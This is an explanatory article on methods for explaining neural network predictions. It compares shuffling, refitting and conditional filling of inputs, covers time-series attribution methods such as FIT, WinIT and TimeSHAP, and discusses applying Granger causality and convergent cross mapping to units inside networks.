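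In the version where x correlates with y, shuffling x still raises the error by 0.32, but refitting the model without x raises it by only about 0.124. The increase from shuffling depends on the coefficient the model gives x, not on how much information only x provides.

Replacing an input with real values chosen at random can produce unrealistic combinations of inputs. Wildi and Hadji Misheva (2022), in *A Time Series Approach to Explainability for Neural Nets*, give the example of a 24-square-metre apartment that ends up with six rooms. They add that in financial series, random replacement ignores time order and can combine price levels and volatility from unrelated periods.

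Hooker and Mentch (2019) showed in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that shuffling can overstate the importance of correlated inputs. They generated data from a linear equation with ten inputs, then trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models on it. The first five inputs each had a coefficient of 1. When all the inputs were independent, shuffling ranked them correctly for every type of model. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling ranked that pair above the other three for both the forests and the neural networks, and frequently above an input with a coefficient of 1.2. The ranking for the linear models was still correct.

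Hooker and Mentch attribute this to extrapolation. If two inputs rise and fall together, the training data contain almost no examples where one is high and the other low, so training doesn't determine what a flexible model predicts there. They trained 100 neural networks on data of this kind and found that the networks' predictions varied much more away from the training data. Shuffling an input creates examples in those regions. A linear model avoids the problem in this experiment because the true relationship is linear everywhere.

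Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the test and got a milder result for neural networks, whose shuffling scores for the correlated pair stayed close to their values for independent inputs. Only the random forests gave inflated scores. The researchers still count the networks' scores as wrong because their reference value for each of the two inputs, which measures unique information, falls from 0.1667 to 0.0332 when the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9. But the coefficients in the equation are still 1, so a score near 0.1667 fairly describes a network that has learned them.

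Their analysis of Boston house prices shows extrapolation more clearly. In a regression with interaction terms, shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots gave a score of about 220, although the variance of the prices was only 84. SHAP, which also combines values from different examples, gave the tax rate a credit of 448 for a house with a predicted price of 6. Some of the artificial inputs used to compute that credit had predicted prices around −1,000. Access to highways had SHAP values as low as about −400. The weights of 10 and −9 would also produce large credits of opposite sign.

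### Filling in from the other inputs

Conditional filling replaces the withheld input with a value drawn from its distribution given the other inputs. This keeps the combinations of inputs realistic if the analyst knows that distribution. In the correlated autoregression, filling in x from the last value of y raises the squared error by about 0.248, exactly twice the increase from refitting. Hooker and Mentch proved that this factor of two holds for linear models in general, up to small estimation errors. Conditional filling therefore measures roughly what Granger's comparison measures, without training a new forecaster.

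It does require a model of the inputs, and the result can depend heavily on that model. Borgonovo and colleagues tried two versions, which both first transform each input to follow a bell curve. Both have a guarantee only if the transformed inputs then follow a joint normal distribution. One version predicts an input from the others and shuffles only the part left unexplained. The other generates "knockoffs", artificial copies that preserve the correlations between inputs. For the zoning variable, the first version cut the score from 220 to 0.72, and the second cut it to 54. Both improve on plain shuffling, but their scores differ by a factor of 75.

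Even with a perfect model of the inputs, conditional filling can't reveal that a network relies on a redundant input. The second network in the opening example uses only x₁, but the score for x₁ is zero.

### Refitting

Refitting trains a new network without the withheld input, so the network isn't given inputs unlike those it was trained on. This takes at least one training run for each input, and usually several, because networks trained from different random starting weights differ slightly.

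Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, compared accuracy on damaged images with and without retraining. (The study of shuffling is by Giles Hooker.) Their classifier was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images with the same damage reached 63.53%. The damaged images therefore still held most of the information needed, and the original network's drop in accuracy is weak evidence of which pixels matter. Unfamiliar images may not explain the whole gap between the two networks, however, because the new one may also have learned to use pixels that the original didn't need.

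Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called remove and retrain, or ROAR. For both training and test images, it deletes the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest, then trains a new network on the altered training images. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better explanation. Several popular methods, including plain gradients and integrated gradients, did no better than a random ranking. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the new network is not the one the explanation describes, and that accuracy may not fall until every copy of redundant information has been removed.

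Another weakness is that the deleted pixels differ from image to image, and *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained model can use their positions as cues. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), Song, Cha and Seo found that the shape of the deleted area matters too. They deleted half of each bird photograph at random, without using an explanation method. Retrained accuracy was 71% when the deleted pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed one solid rectangle.

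Blurring an explanation makes the deleted area more like a solid block. Blurring can't add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, so a good ROAR score is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful to a network. Granger's own comparison is less exposed to these problems because it removes the same series from every example and the gap always has the same shape.

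### Training with missing inputs

Input dropout is a compromise between masking and refitting. It replaces randomly chosen inputs with a stand-in during training, so the network learns to predict from incomplete data. One network can then replace many reduced models, and masking inputs later no longer presents it with unfamiliar data.

Training a network with inputs sometimes withheld can make it less accurate when it has all of them. Suppose a linear network trains on the two identical inputs, and each is set to zero half the time. The best weights are then ⅔ and ⅔. The network outputs 4/3 of y with both inputs and ⅔ of y with one, so the squared error is 1/9 either way. Withholding one input doesn't increase the error, which agrees with refitting, but the forecast from both inputs is no longer perfect. A nonlinear network could avoid this loss of accuracy by copying whichever input is present.

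Training a model with missing inputs doesn't always stop masking from shifting its predictions. Sridhar and colleagues fine-tuned existing models in this way, masking each part of the input half the time. They then measured how far masking shifted the overall frequencies of the predicted classes (zero means no shift). The shift was only 0.00067 for the brain scans, but 0.17 and 0.15 for the language model Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of medical questions.

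They also propose an alternative that needs less computation. It leaves the network's weights unchanged and fits a small linear correction to its outputs. This correction often reduced the shift by more than fine-tuning did. However, it is trained to turn the network's output for a masked input into the class the network predicted for the complete input. Scores computed after fine-tuning or correction describe the altered model, so an analyst who wants to explain the original still has to show that the two models work alike.

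### Inputs that work only together

Synergy, the opposite of redundancy, occurs when inputs are useful only together. Suppose y = x₁x₂, where the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and a network computes the product exactly. Without x₁, the best forecast is zero whatever the value of x₂, and the squared error rises from 0 to 1, the full variance of y. Withholding x₂ has the same effect. Each input therefore accounts for all of the accuracy, and the two increases in error add up to 2, twice the variance of y.

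A pairwise Granger test detects neither input, because adding either one to a forecast that lacks the other doesn't improve the forecast. Shuffling x₁ in the trained network gives an error of 2, which is worse than always guessing zero, because the network still multiplies x₂ by the shuffled value, an unrelated number.

Withholding both inputs together helps to distinguish the two cases. With identical inputs, the error after refitting doesn't rise if one is withheld, but rises by 1 if both are. With the product, it rises by 1 whether one or both are withheld. Hooker and Mentch showed that such joint scores can't be calculated from single-input scores, and they recommend removing pairs and refitting as the most reliable check they know of. With 20 inputs, this means testing 190 pairs, and three identical inputs would still go undetected.

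### True to the model or true to the data

Shapley values also depend on these choices, because computing them requires withholding many different groups of inputs. SHAP was originally defined with conditional filling, but its software used unconditional sampling as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that unconditional sampling was the correct definition and that conditional filling was a mistake.

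Their main example has two inputs that are always equal, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a function that returns x₁. When both are 1, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above its average. Unconditional sampling gives the whole 0.5 to x₁. Conditional filling gives 0.25 to each input, although x₂ has no effect on the output, because the analyst uses x₂ to fill in x₁ when only x₁ is missing.

Janzing and colleagues distinguish a property of an object in the world from the number that enters the program. Correlations between properties exist in the world, but someone can change one number in the program without changing the others, so the other inputs should keep their usual joint distribution. They also tested linear functions and found that unconditional sampling came closer to the known contributions. This evidence is nearly circular because they defined a contribution as the coefficient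 times the input's distance from its average, which is exactly the unconditional Shapley value of a linear function.

Unconditional sampling can score a network on inputs that never occur, such as small apartments with six rooms. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) concluded that the choice between conditional and unconditional sampling depends on what the explanation is for. Someone refused a loan, for example, wants to know how the bank's model works. Using data from a lending website, the researchers had simulated applicants set their highest-ranked features to the average, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the ranking came from unconditional sampling than from conditional sampling. But the test favours the unconditional method because it also changes inputs without regard to their correlations. A real applicant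 may be unable to change income without changing other things.

For the opposite case, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one input from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than unconditional scores did, because they gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. Unconditional scores did about as well when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which shares weight among correlated inputs. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating the conditional scores took six hours.

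Crediting inputs that a model doesn't use can also be useful in an audit. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths without using body mass index as an input. The index still had some importance under conditional Shapley values because it correlates with waist size and other inputs. The same approach might show that a model has a proxy for a sensitive attribute that its designers left out.

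Being "true to the data" means only respecting the correlations among the inputs, not finding the structure that generated the data. If a weather network used only air pressure, conditional Shapley values would still credit the barometer reading, because it is correlated with air pressure. For model dependence, Janzing and colleagues have the better argument, provided that the artificial inputs are ones the network might actually receive. Granger's comparison concerns the data, since it measures what information a series adds without reference to any particular network.

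*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy. The causal Shapley values mentioned in the previous section are a third option, in which the filling depends on why the inputs correlate (*Causal Shapley Values*, 2020). If x₁ causes x₂, setting x₁ should change the values used for x₂, but not the reverse. If a hidden common cause drives both, setting one should not affect the other, and for a linear model the result equals the unconditional one.

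## How can an explanation follow a network's behaviour through time?

A forecasting network may depend heavily on an input one week and hardly at all the next, and a score averaged over the whole series hides this change. Some researchers therefore compute the network's derivatives at every time step and study them as new time series. Others score each observation by its effect on the prediction to find out when it mattered.

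### Three fits of one small network

Wildi and Hadji Misheva used a very small network to show why its weights are a poor guide to what it does. They generated data from y = x + noise, rescaled both series to lie between 0 and 1, and fitted

o = σ(b₂ + w₂ σ(b₁ + w₁x))

where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. The network has one hidden unit, two weights (w₁ and w₂) and two added constants called biases (b₁ and b₂). They fitted it three times to the same data, changing the random starting values or the training algorithm. The last two rows of the table follow from their parameters.

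| | First fit | Second fit | Third fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer weight w₁ | 5.654 | −4.156 | 1.715 |
| First-layer bias b₁ | −2.057 | 0.703 | 2.122 |
| Output weight w₂ | 3.144 | −5.146 | 42.696 |
| Output bias b₂ | −1.951 | 1.255 | −40.445 |
| Mean squared error | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.890 |
| Output at x = 0.5 | 0.549 | 0.554 | 0.546 |
| Slope at x = 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

All three networks' forecasts rise with x at a similar rate, and their errors differ by only about 1%, although judging by the first-layer weight w₁ alone, x would lower the forecast in one of them. The sign of w₁ alone doesn't show the direction of the effect. Because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), reversing the signs of w₁, b₁ and w₂, and adding the old w₂ to b₂, leaves every output unchanged. Training also stops short of the best possible fit, so the final weights depend partly on their starting values.

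### Linear and quadratic parameter data

Wildi and Hadji Misheva's alternative is to ignore the weights and describe how the output responds to the inputs at each time step. For n inputs x₁ₜ, …, xₙₜ and an output oₜ, they compute the derivatives

wᵢₜ = ∂oₜ/∂xᵢₜ

and then an intercept

bₜ = oₜ − (w₁ₜx₁ₜ + … + wₙₜxₙₜ)

The linear formula bₜ + w₁ₜx₁ₜ + … + wₙₜxₙₜ then reproduces the network's output at time t exactly. Recording the bias and the n weights at each of T time steps gives a table, called linear parameter data, with T rows and n + 1 columns, however large the network is.

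The chain rule gives the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its inputs, layer by layer. Training uses the same rule to differentiate the error with respect to the weights. Because a derivative describes an infinitely small change, the method doesn't need the artificial inputs that Wildi and Hadji Misheva had criticized in shuffling.

For example, a network might learn o = 0.5y + 0.4x², the squared version of the first section's autoregression, where y and x are the latest values of the two series. The derivative of o is 0.5 with respect to y and 0.8x with respect to x.

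| y | x | Output | Intercept | Derivative for y | Derivative for x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.1 | −1.6 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the first row, −1.6 + 0.5 × 1 + 1.6 × 2 = 2.1, as required. The column for y is constant because the network is linear in y. The network stays the same, but the column for x changes because x has moved to a different part of the curve.

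Quadratic parameter data are the second derivatives, which measure how fast each first derivative changes as the inputs change. In the example, the second derivative is 0.8 for x and 0 for y at every step. With n inputs, each output has n² second derivatives per time step, because the derivative for one input can depend on the value of another. Wildi and Hadji Misheva mostly recommend examining the n values that pair each input with itself. A linear network's second derivatives are zero everywhere, so large values point to nonlinearity.

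The same calculation works for any smooth function of the output. For instance, differentiating the mean squared error shows which time points most influence the error, and might reveal that a network has overfitted a particular episode.

### Bitcoin and the S&P 500

In their main case study, Wildi and Hadji Misheva use a network with 100 hidden units and 801 parameters to forecast the next day's Bitcoin return from the last six daily returns. They trained it 100 times from different random starts on data from 2014 to December 2017, then computed the derivatives on data from 2018 to mid-2021.

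Averaged over the 100 networks, the derivatives for the six lags were nearly equal and nearly constant, at about 0.063 to 0.067. The average forecast was therefore close to 0.0015 plus 0.065 times the sum of the last six returns. The networks had learned little more than a moving average, which would be very hard to see from 801 parameters.

The derivatives of individual networks differed from one another by far more than the average moved over time. Wildi and Hadji Misheva attribute this mainly to random initialization and imperfect optimization. Changing the software, training algorithm or network size made little difference. Choosing the best network didn't solve the problem either, because trading performance in the training period had a correlation of −0.138 with performance afterwards. An analysis of one network's derivatives would therefore partly reflect that network's random initialization.

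The average derivatives moved slightly, and the movements for different lags had correlations of about 0.98 with one another. The derivatives of individual networks differed in level but also moved with the average. Wildi and Hadji Misheva conjecture that this common movement comes from changes in the process that generates the data. But a trained network's derivatives depend only on its current inputs, here the last six returns. In the networks they describe, the output unit is also a sigmoid, which multiplies all six derivatives by the same factor, o(1 − o). Some common movement would therefore appear even if the process that generates the data never changed.

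They also tested the movements as a warning signal. Their rule sold Bitcoin whenever the average derivative for the sixth lag fell into the lowest seventh of its values over the previous 100 days. The average return on the day after a sell signal was −0.509%, compared with 0.142% over all days. The rule had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to its variability) of 1.3, compared with 0.7 for holding Bitcoin. The evidence is modest because it comes from one price history and the signal contains no information beyond the last six returns.

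Networks given five lagged returns of the S&P 500 share index did not systematically beat holding the index between 2019 and 2021. Their average derivatives were again almost constant. A rule that sold when the intercept was unusually low had a Sharpe ratio of 1.75, compared with 0.95 for holding the index.

When Wildi and Hadji Misheva trained the networks on prices instead of returns, the derivatives drifted in ways they could not interpret. They considered this a reason to distrust the forecasts. They also warned that a strong trend can push sigmoid units into the flat ends of their curves.

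### What a local derivative misses

A unit on the flat part of its curve is saturated, so its derivative is almost zero even when the input matters a great deal. Suppose a network raises an alarm according to σ(10(x − 1)). At x = 3, the output is almost exactly 1 and the derivative is about 0.00000002. Linear parameter data would attribute almost all of the output to the intercept rather than to x, even though the alarm would switch off if x fell to 0.

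Derivatives can also mislead about large changes even when the network isn't saturated. In the network o = 0.5y + 0.4x², the derivative of o with respect to x is 1.6 at x = 2. Extending that slope to x = 0 predicts that the output would fall by 3.2, but it would actually fall by 1.6.

Integrated gradients deal with both problems by averaging the derivative along a straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x:

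score of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the line

where F is the network's output. With a reference of zero, x gets a score of 1.6 in the squared example and almost exactly 1 in the alarm example. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series*, a survey, García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete (2025) stress that the scores always add up to the difference between the actual and reference outputs. But the analyst again has to choose a stand-in value, and the inputs along the line may be unlike any in the training data.

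An explanation can also follow the parameters of a simple model instead of the network's derivatives. López and Sobieczky (2024), in *Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Predictive Time Series Corrections*, train a complex model to correct the errors of a simple forecasting model. They then subtract the correction from the most recent data, refit the simple model, and report how much its parameters change. Suppose a series is 0 for the first half of a window and 2 for the second, and the simple model is a constant. The first fit gives 1, so the correction in the second half is also 1. Subtracting it leaves zeros followed by ones, and refitting gives 0.5, so the parameter has fallen by 0.5. Repeating this as the window slides along the series shows how the effect of the correction varies over time. Each result describes a whole stretch of data, so it depends on the window length and on how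 well the simple model suits the data.

### Scoring a new observation

A doctor may want to know which measurement made a patient's predicted risk jump, and when. FIT (Feature Importance in Time), which Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020) introduced in *What went wrong and when?*, scores the observations that arrive at each time step. For a feature S at time t, the score is

I(S, t) = KL(p(y | all data to t) ‖ p(y | data to t − 1)) − KL(p(y | all data to t) ‖ p(y | data to t − 1 and S at t))

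KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the second section. The first term measures how far all the new data moved the prediction. The second term measures how much of that move remains unexplained when S is the only new observation.

Suppose a network's predicted risk rises from 20% to 80% when a new heart rate and a new temperature arrive. The first term is 0.8 ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2 ÷ 0.8), or about 0.832. If the new heart rate alone would have raised the risk to 70%, the second term is 0.026 and heart rate scores 0.806. If the new temperature alone would have left the risk at 20%, temperature scores zero. If the new temperature alone would have lowered the risk to 10%, temperature scores −0.531, because it moves the prediction away from 80%.

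FIT gets the prediction from S alone by filling in the other new observations with samples from a generative model conditioned on the past and the new value of S. This is the conditional filling described in the previous section, except that FIT keeps the feature it is scoring and withholds the others, whereas Granger's comparison withholds the feature being scored. If two new readings always match, FIT can give each full credit, even though dropping either one would not make the prediction worse. FIT can also score several features together, which helps when only their combination matters.

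FIT explains changes in a prediction rather than its level. If the risk stays at 80% because the heart rate stays high, the first term is zero and no observation can get a positive score. In one of FIT's main tests, the simulated data switch between two states, and a different feature determines the outcome in each. FIT had a 79.8% chance of scoring an important observation above an unimportant one, compared with 56.5% for integrated gradients, the next best method. However, Tonekaboni and colleagues counted an observation as important only at the moment of a switch, although the outcome depends on the active feature at every step, so the test favoured FIT's own definition of importance.

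They also tested FIT on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, where networks predicted death and the need for treatments such as ventilation. For each method, they overwrote each patient's 50 highest-scoring observations with earlier values and measured how much accuracy fell. Overwriting FIT's choices reduced accuracy the most for predictions of death, but five of the other methods produced larger drops for treatments.

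### Delayed effects

FIT compares predictions only at the time step when an observation arrives, so it misses observations that take effect later. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, address this with WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time). Let i(a, b) be the change in the prediction at time b when a feature is hidden from time a to time b. The importance of its value at time a for the prediction at time b is

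I(a, b) = i(a, b) − i(a + 1, b)

Suppose a spike in a feature on Monday changes a prediction on Wednesday. Hiding the feature from Monday to Wednesday changes the prediction by 0.7, and hiding it only on Tuesday and Wednesday changes it by 0.1. WinIT gives Monday's value the difference, 0.6, as its score. Hiding Monday's value alone might have had little effect, because Tuesday's value often indicates what Monday's was. WinIT averages these scores over a window of later predictions.

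Leung and colleagues tested this with data in which a spike in one series changes the correct label, either immediately or two steps later. They scored the methods by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if a method ranks the true spike first every time and close to 0 if it ranks at random. FIT fell from 0.803 without the delay to 0.002 with it, while WinIT scored 1.0 and 0.996. DeepLIFT, a gradient-based method not designed for time series, scored 0.887 and 0.883. WinIT's window must cover the delay, and its running time grows in proportion to the window length.

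### TimeSHAP

A recurrent network reads a sequence one event at a time and carries information forward in a hidden state. Applying SHAP only to the latest event ignores what the hidden state contains about earlier ones. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) instead alters the whole sequence. It estimates Shapley values for whole events, for features across all events, and for single values of a feature at one event, which it calls cells. To remove a value, it substitutes the feature's average in the training data.

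A sequence of 60 events has about 10¹⁸ subsets, so TimeSHAP first groups the old events together. It splits the sequence into an older and a newer part, which leaves only four combinations to test. It moves the split back in time until the older part's score falls below a chosen threshold, then treats that part as one event.

Bento and colleagues used TimeSHAP on a bank's network for detecting stolen accounts. When the network predicted fraud, they could group about 90% of the sequence, and the latest event accounted for only 41% of the score on average. The client's age also had a notably high score, and a later audit confirmed that the network wrongly flagged older clients more often. TimeSHAP was useful because it suggested a specific problem that the bank could check by other means.

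### Benchmarks

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) was the first broad test of explanation methods on multivariate time series. It used 70 datasets, most with 50 features over 50 time steps and a signal added at known places. The networks classified these data with more than 95% accuracy, but the explanations were often poor. Methods tended to find the right time steps but highlight nearly every feature within them. The network's architecture affected the results more than the choice of explanation method did.

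Ismail and colleagues improved the results by scoring time and features separately. Their procedure masks each time step and measures how much the explanation changes. It then does the same for each feature within the important steps and multiplies the two scores. García-García and colleagues describe a similar split in Cascarino and colleagues' work on financial series, where integrated gradients were better at finding when something mattered and shuffling was better at finding which variable mattered.

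A network may need only some parts of the signal, so knowing where the signal is doesn't show which parts the network uses. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) therefore defines the correct explanation through interventions on the model's inputs. On real data, researchers usually delete the highest-scoring observations and see how the prediction changes.

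When a test overwrites the readings in a time series that a method picks as important, the result depends on how much it overwrites. Overwriting one reading removes little information if the next is almost the same, so Tonekaboni and colleagues also overwrote every later reading of the feature. Leung and colleagues noticed that this favours methods that pick early observations, because more of the series is then overwritten. When they stopped overwriting once the feature had changed substantially, the relative performance of gradient-based and removal-based methods changed, but WinIT still ranked first.

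Deleting many observations at once can also hide their effects. If one observation raises a predicted risk by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, deleting both changes nothing, and a method that correctly found them looks useless. In *TIMING*, Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) delete observations one at a time and add up the sizes of the changes, which gives 0.6 here. The table shows part of their results for predicting deaths in intensive care. The first column is the share of predictions that stayed the same when 10% of the observations were deleted at once, where lower is better. The second is their new measure, the sum of the changes, where higher is better.

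| Method | Predictions unchanged | Sum of successive changes |
|---|---|---|
| Extrmask | 0.930 | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 0.981 | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 0.991 | 0.027 |
| Integrated gradients, ranked by size | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| Integrated gradients, ranked with sign | 0.855 | 0.248 |
| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.366 |

Ranking the same integrated gradients by signed value instead of by absolute size moved them from third to first place on the old measure. On the new measure, the unsigned version easily beat three more recent methods. TIMING, which leaves some segments of the series intact while integrating over the rest, did slightly better than unsigned integrated gradients, but its lead is about the size of the reported error margin.

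Results for forecasting also vary from one dataset to another. *NVExplain* (2026) replaces the lags that a method ranks highest with the series' average, then counts how many of the forecasts, from near to distant, change enough to pass its test. These are the pass rates in percent:

| Dataset | Random ranking | Attention weights | Integrated gradients | TimeSHAP | NVExplain, flow version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
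| Electricity transformers | 13.9 | 21.8 | 83.8 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Exchange rates | 17.3 | 13.3 | 83.8 | 67.6 | 88.9 |
| Influenza | 17.0 | 15.6 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 67.1 |
| Weather | 7.4 | 54.2 | 48.5 | 64.8 | 96.3 |

Attention weights did worse than a random ranking on two datasets but beat integrated gradients on the weather data. The test may have favoured TimeSHAP somewhat, because TimeSHAP also usually replaces missing values with an average.

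*TimeSAE* (2026) criticises integrated gradients for a different reason, which is that they spread importance over many lags when explaining a large pretrained forecasting model. Its method highlights fewer regions, which the paper describes as more faithful. But a broad explanation is correct if the network uses many lags, as the Bitcoin networks did.

Neighbouring values in a series are often nearly redundant, so it is harder to say what score each should get. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) tests this with two inputs, where the later value x₂ is always a fixed multiple δ of the earlier value x₁. One network outputs βx₂ and another outputs βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁). The added term is always zero on real data, so both networks give identical forecasts. Plain gradients gave x₁ a score of 0 in the first network and 0.25 in the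 second, and TimeSHAP gave it 0 and 0.11.

The paper counts the nonzero scores as errors, because x₁ adds nothing once x₂ is known. This is close to Granger's criterion, but applied to the network's forecast instead of the real outcome. As with the two identical inputs in the previous section, whether the scores are wrong depends on whether x₁ could ever change on its own. A third method, ShapTime, gave x₁ a score of 1.27 even when the network was βx₂ and the two inputs were only correlated, which is wrong whether or not x₁ could change on its own.

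*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that such conflicts arise because evaluation criteria differ in how they interpret an explanation's claim, which comparisons they use to test it, and how they combine the results. For the two identical forecasters, the criteria differ in the comparisons they use.

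## Can Granger causality trace influence between the units inside a network?

The methods described so far explain how a network's output depends on its inputs. Researchers can also apply Granger's test to the recorded activity of the units inside the network, as neuroscientists do with recordings of a brain. Unlike with a brain, anyone who has the network can check the result against its connections.

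### Which networks have a past

Recurrent networks suit this approach best. They read a sequence one step at a time, and each unit's value depends on the current input and on the units' values one step earlier:

hₜ = f(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ)

Here h is the list of unit values, x is the input, W and U are tables of weights, and f is the nonlinear function. Running a network of 50 units for 1,000 steps gives 50 time series of 1,000 values each. To test whether unit 3 influences unit 7, an analyst forecasts unit 7 from the past of all 50 units, then again without unit 3's past. If the weight from unit 3 to unit 7 in W is zero, there is no direct link. Both forecasts should also use the network's inputs. Otherwise unit 3 may improve the forecast only because both units receive the same signal.

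A feedforward network processes each input independently. A series of inputs produces a series of values for each unit, but no unit's value at one step can affect another unit at the next. Any Granger link between the units' series therefore comes from patterns in the inputs.

It is less clear whether Granger causality can be applied to transformers. Each transformer layer contains several attention heads, which compute separate attention weights and averages. Mechanistic Validity, an online toolkit for checking explanations of such networks, treats the order of the layers as time. Its *C07 — Granger Causality* describes a test of whether an earlier head's output improves the prediction of a later head, across many texts, beyond what the later head's "own history" provides. But a head belongs to only one layer, so it has no history of its own across layers. Head 3 in layer 6, for example,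 has different weights from head 3 in layer 5 and is not a later state of it.

Mechanistic Validity's *A07 — Granger Causality / Transfer Entropy* avoids this problem by conditioning on the other components that could influence the later head. However, the architecture already determines the direction of influence. While the network processes one token (a word or part of a word), layer 5 can affect layer 6 but not the reverse. All the heads also read from the residual stream, a shared vector that each layer adds to, so two heads may be related only because they receive the same information. Mechanistic Validity warns of this and recommends using the results only to pick candidates for direct experiments.

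### The problem of determinism

Suppose unit C copies unit A one step later, with some added noise:

Cₜ = Aₜ₋₁ + noise

Let A be white noise with variance 1, and let the added noise have variance s. The past of C doesn't help predict A, so the reduced model has an error variance of 1 + s. The full model has an error variance of s, so the Granger measure is ln((1 + s) ÷ s).

| Noise variance s | Granger measure from A to C | Rise in C when A rises by 1 |
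|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 4.62 | 1 |
| 0 | undefined | 1 |

The connection has a weight of 1 in every row, but the measure grows without limit as the noise shrinks. This is a serious problem for neural networks because they usually run without noise, so the same weights and inputs always give the same unit values. If an analyst records everything and uses a full model of the right form, the model's error is zero and the ratio is undefined. A linear model will usually still leave some error, but only because it can't reproduce the network's nonlinear function, so the measure then partly reflects how badly the linear model fits.

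Determinism can also make Granger causality miss a real influence. Suppose Cₜ = Aₜ₋₁ and Aₜ = −Cₜ₋₁. Substituting one equation into the other gives Cₜ = −Cₜ₋₂, so C's own past predicts it perfectly. Adding A can't improve the forecast, even though C only copies A's previous value.

An analyst could inject noise into the units, but the result would depend on where the noise goes. If A receives independent noise of variance a and C receives independent noise of variance c, the measure from A to C is ln(1 + a/c). (For the series to be stationary, the link from C to A has to be slightly weaker than 1, which doesn't change this formula.) The measure is 0.69 if both units receive equal noise, however small, and zero if only C receives noise. An analyst who can add noise to a unit can also change the unit's value directly and observe the effect.

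### Convergent cross mapping

Ecologists have a similar problem with animal populations, whose dynamics can be partly deterministic. *Detecting Causality in Complex Ecosystems* (Sugihara, May and colleagues, 2012) argued that Granger causality requires separability, meaning that removing a cause from the model also removes the information about it. Separability fails in a deterministic system where X drives Y, because the history of Y already contains the information about X. This follows from Takens' theorem, which implies that the recent history of one variable is generally enough to reconstruct the state of the whole system. In the example above, two successive values of C also determine A.

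Their alternative, convergent cross mapping, turns this redundancy into evidence. If X drives Y, an analyst should be able to recover X from the history of Y. For example, fish populations can carry a trace of past weather, but the weather carries no trace of the fish. The Sugihara and colleagues procedure has four steps:

1. Describe each moment by the last few values of Y, say E of them.
2. For a given moment, find the E + 1 other moments with the most similar recent histories.
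3. Average the values of X at those moments, giving closer matches more weight, to get an estimate of X.
4. Repeat with more data and check whether the correlation between the estimated and actual values of X rises and then levels off.

The last step, convergence, is meant to separate causation from correlation. In a deterministic system, more data provide closer matches and therefore better estimates.

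Sugihara and colleagues simulated two species that affect each other but have a correlation of only 0.0054 over 1,000 steps. Cross mapping detected the influence in both directions. In a simulation of five species, it found all the links and no false ones. They also applied the method to catches of sardines and anchovies off California, where one species tends to be abundant when the other is scarce. They found no sign that the two affect each other, but both catches contained information about sea temperature.

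Sugihara and colleagues say convergent cross mapping works best when the system is nonlinear, has few dimensions and is not too noisy. If X drives Y so strongly that Y simply follows it, cross mapping works in both directions even though Y does not influence X. The method can also link variables that are connected only through others, such as foxes and grass when foxes eat rabbits and rabbits eat grass. *Distinguishing time-delayed causal interactions using convergent cross mapping* adds time lags to the method, which helped to separate strong one-way driving from two-way influence and to resolve causal chains in several examples.

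These conditions look hard to meet in a large recurrent network. Varied inputs may spread its activity across many dimensions, which would require a lot of data. If every unit can reach every other through some path, the basic method may link every pair of units, which would reveal little about the wiring.

### A decision network with known wiring

*Can multivariate Granger causality detect directed connectivity…?* (Asadpour and Wong-Lin, 2024) tests conditional Granger causality on a simulated network that chooses between left and right. The network has six units, each representing a population of neurons. Two accumulate evidence for the two sides, two trigger the movement, one inhibits other units, and one tracks uncertainty. The simulation includes random noise, so it avoids the problem of full determinism.

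They ran 2,000 trials at each level of difficulty and analyzed correct and wrong choices separately. They aligned the recordings to the start of the stimulus or to the moment of decision. The test assumes stationarity, but the network's behaviour changes during a trial, so they applied the test in short sliding windows of 75 to 400 milliseconds.

The connections showed up best when the choice was hard, with the two inputs differing by less than 4%, and when the windows were 100 milliseconds long. Easier trials and longer windows didn't reveal the links found after the stimulus began. Results also differed between correct and wrong choices, although the wiring was the same. Between the inhibitory and uncertainty units, the measure was below 0.5 for correct choices and about 1.9 for wrong ones.

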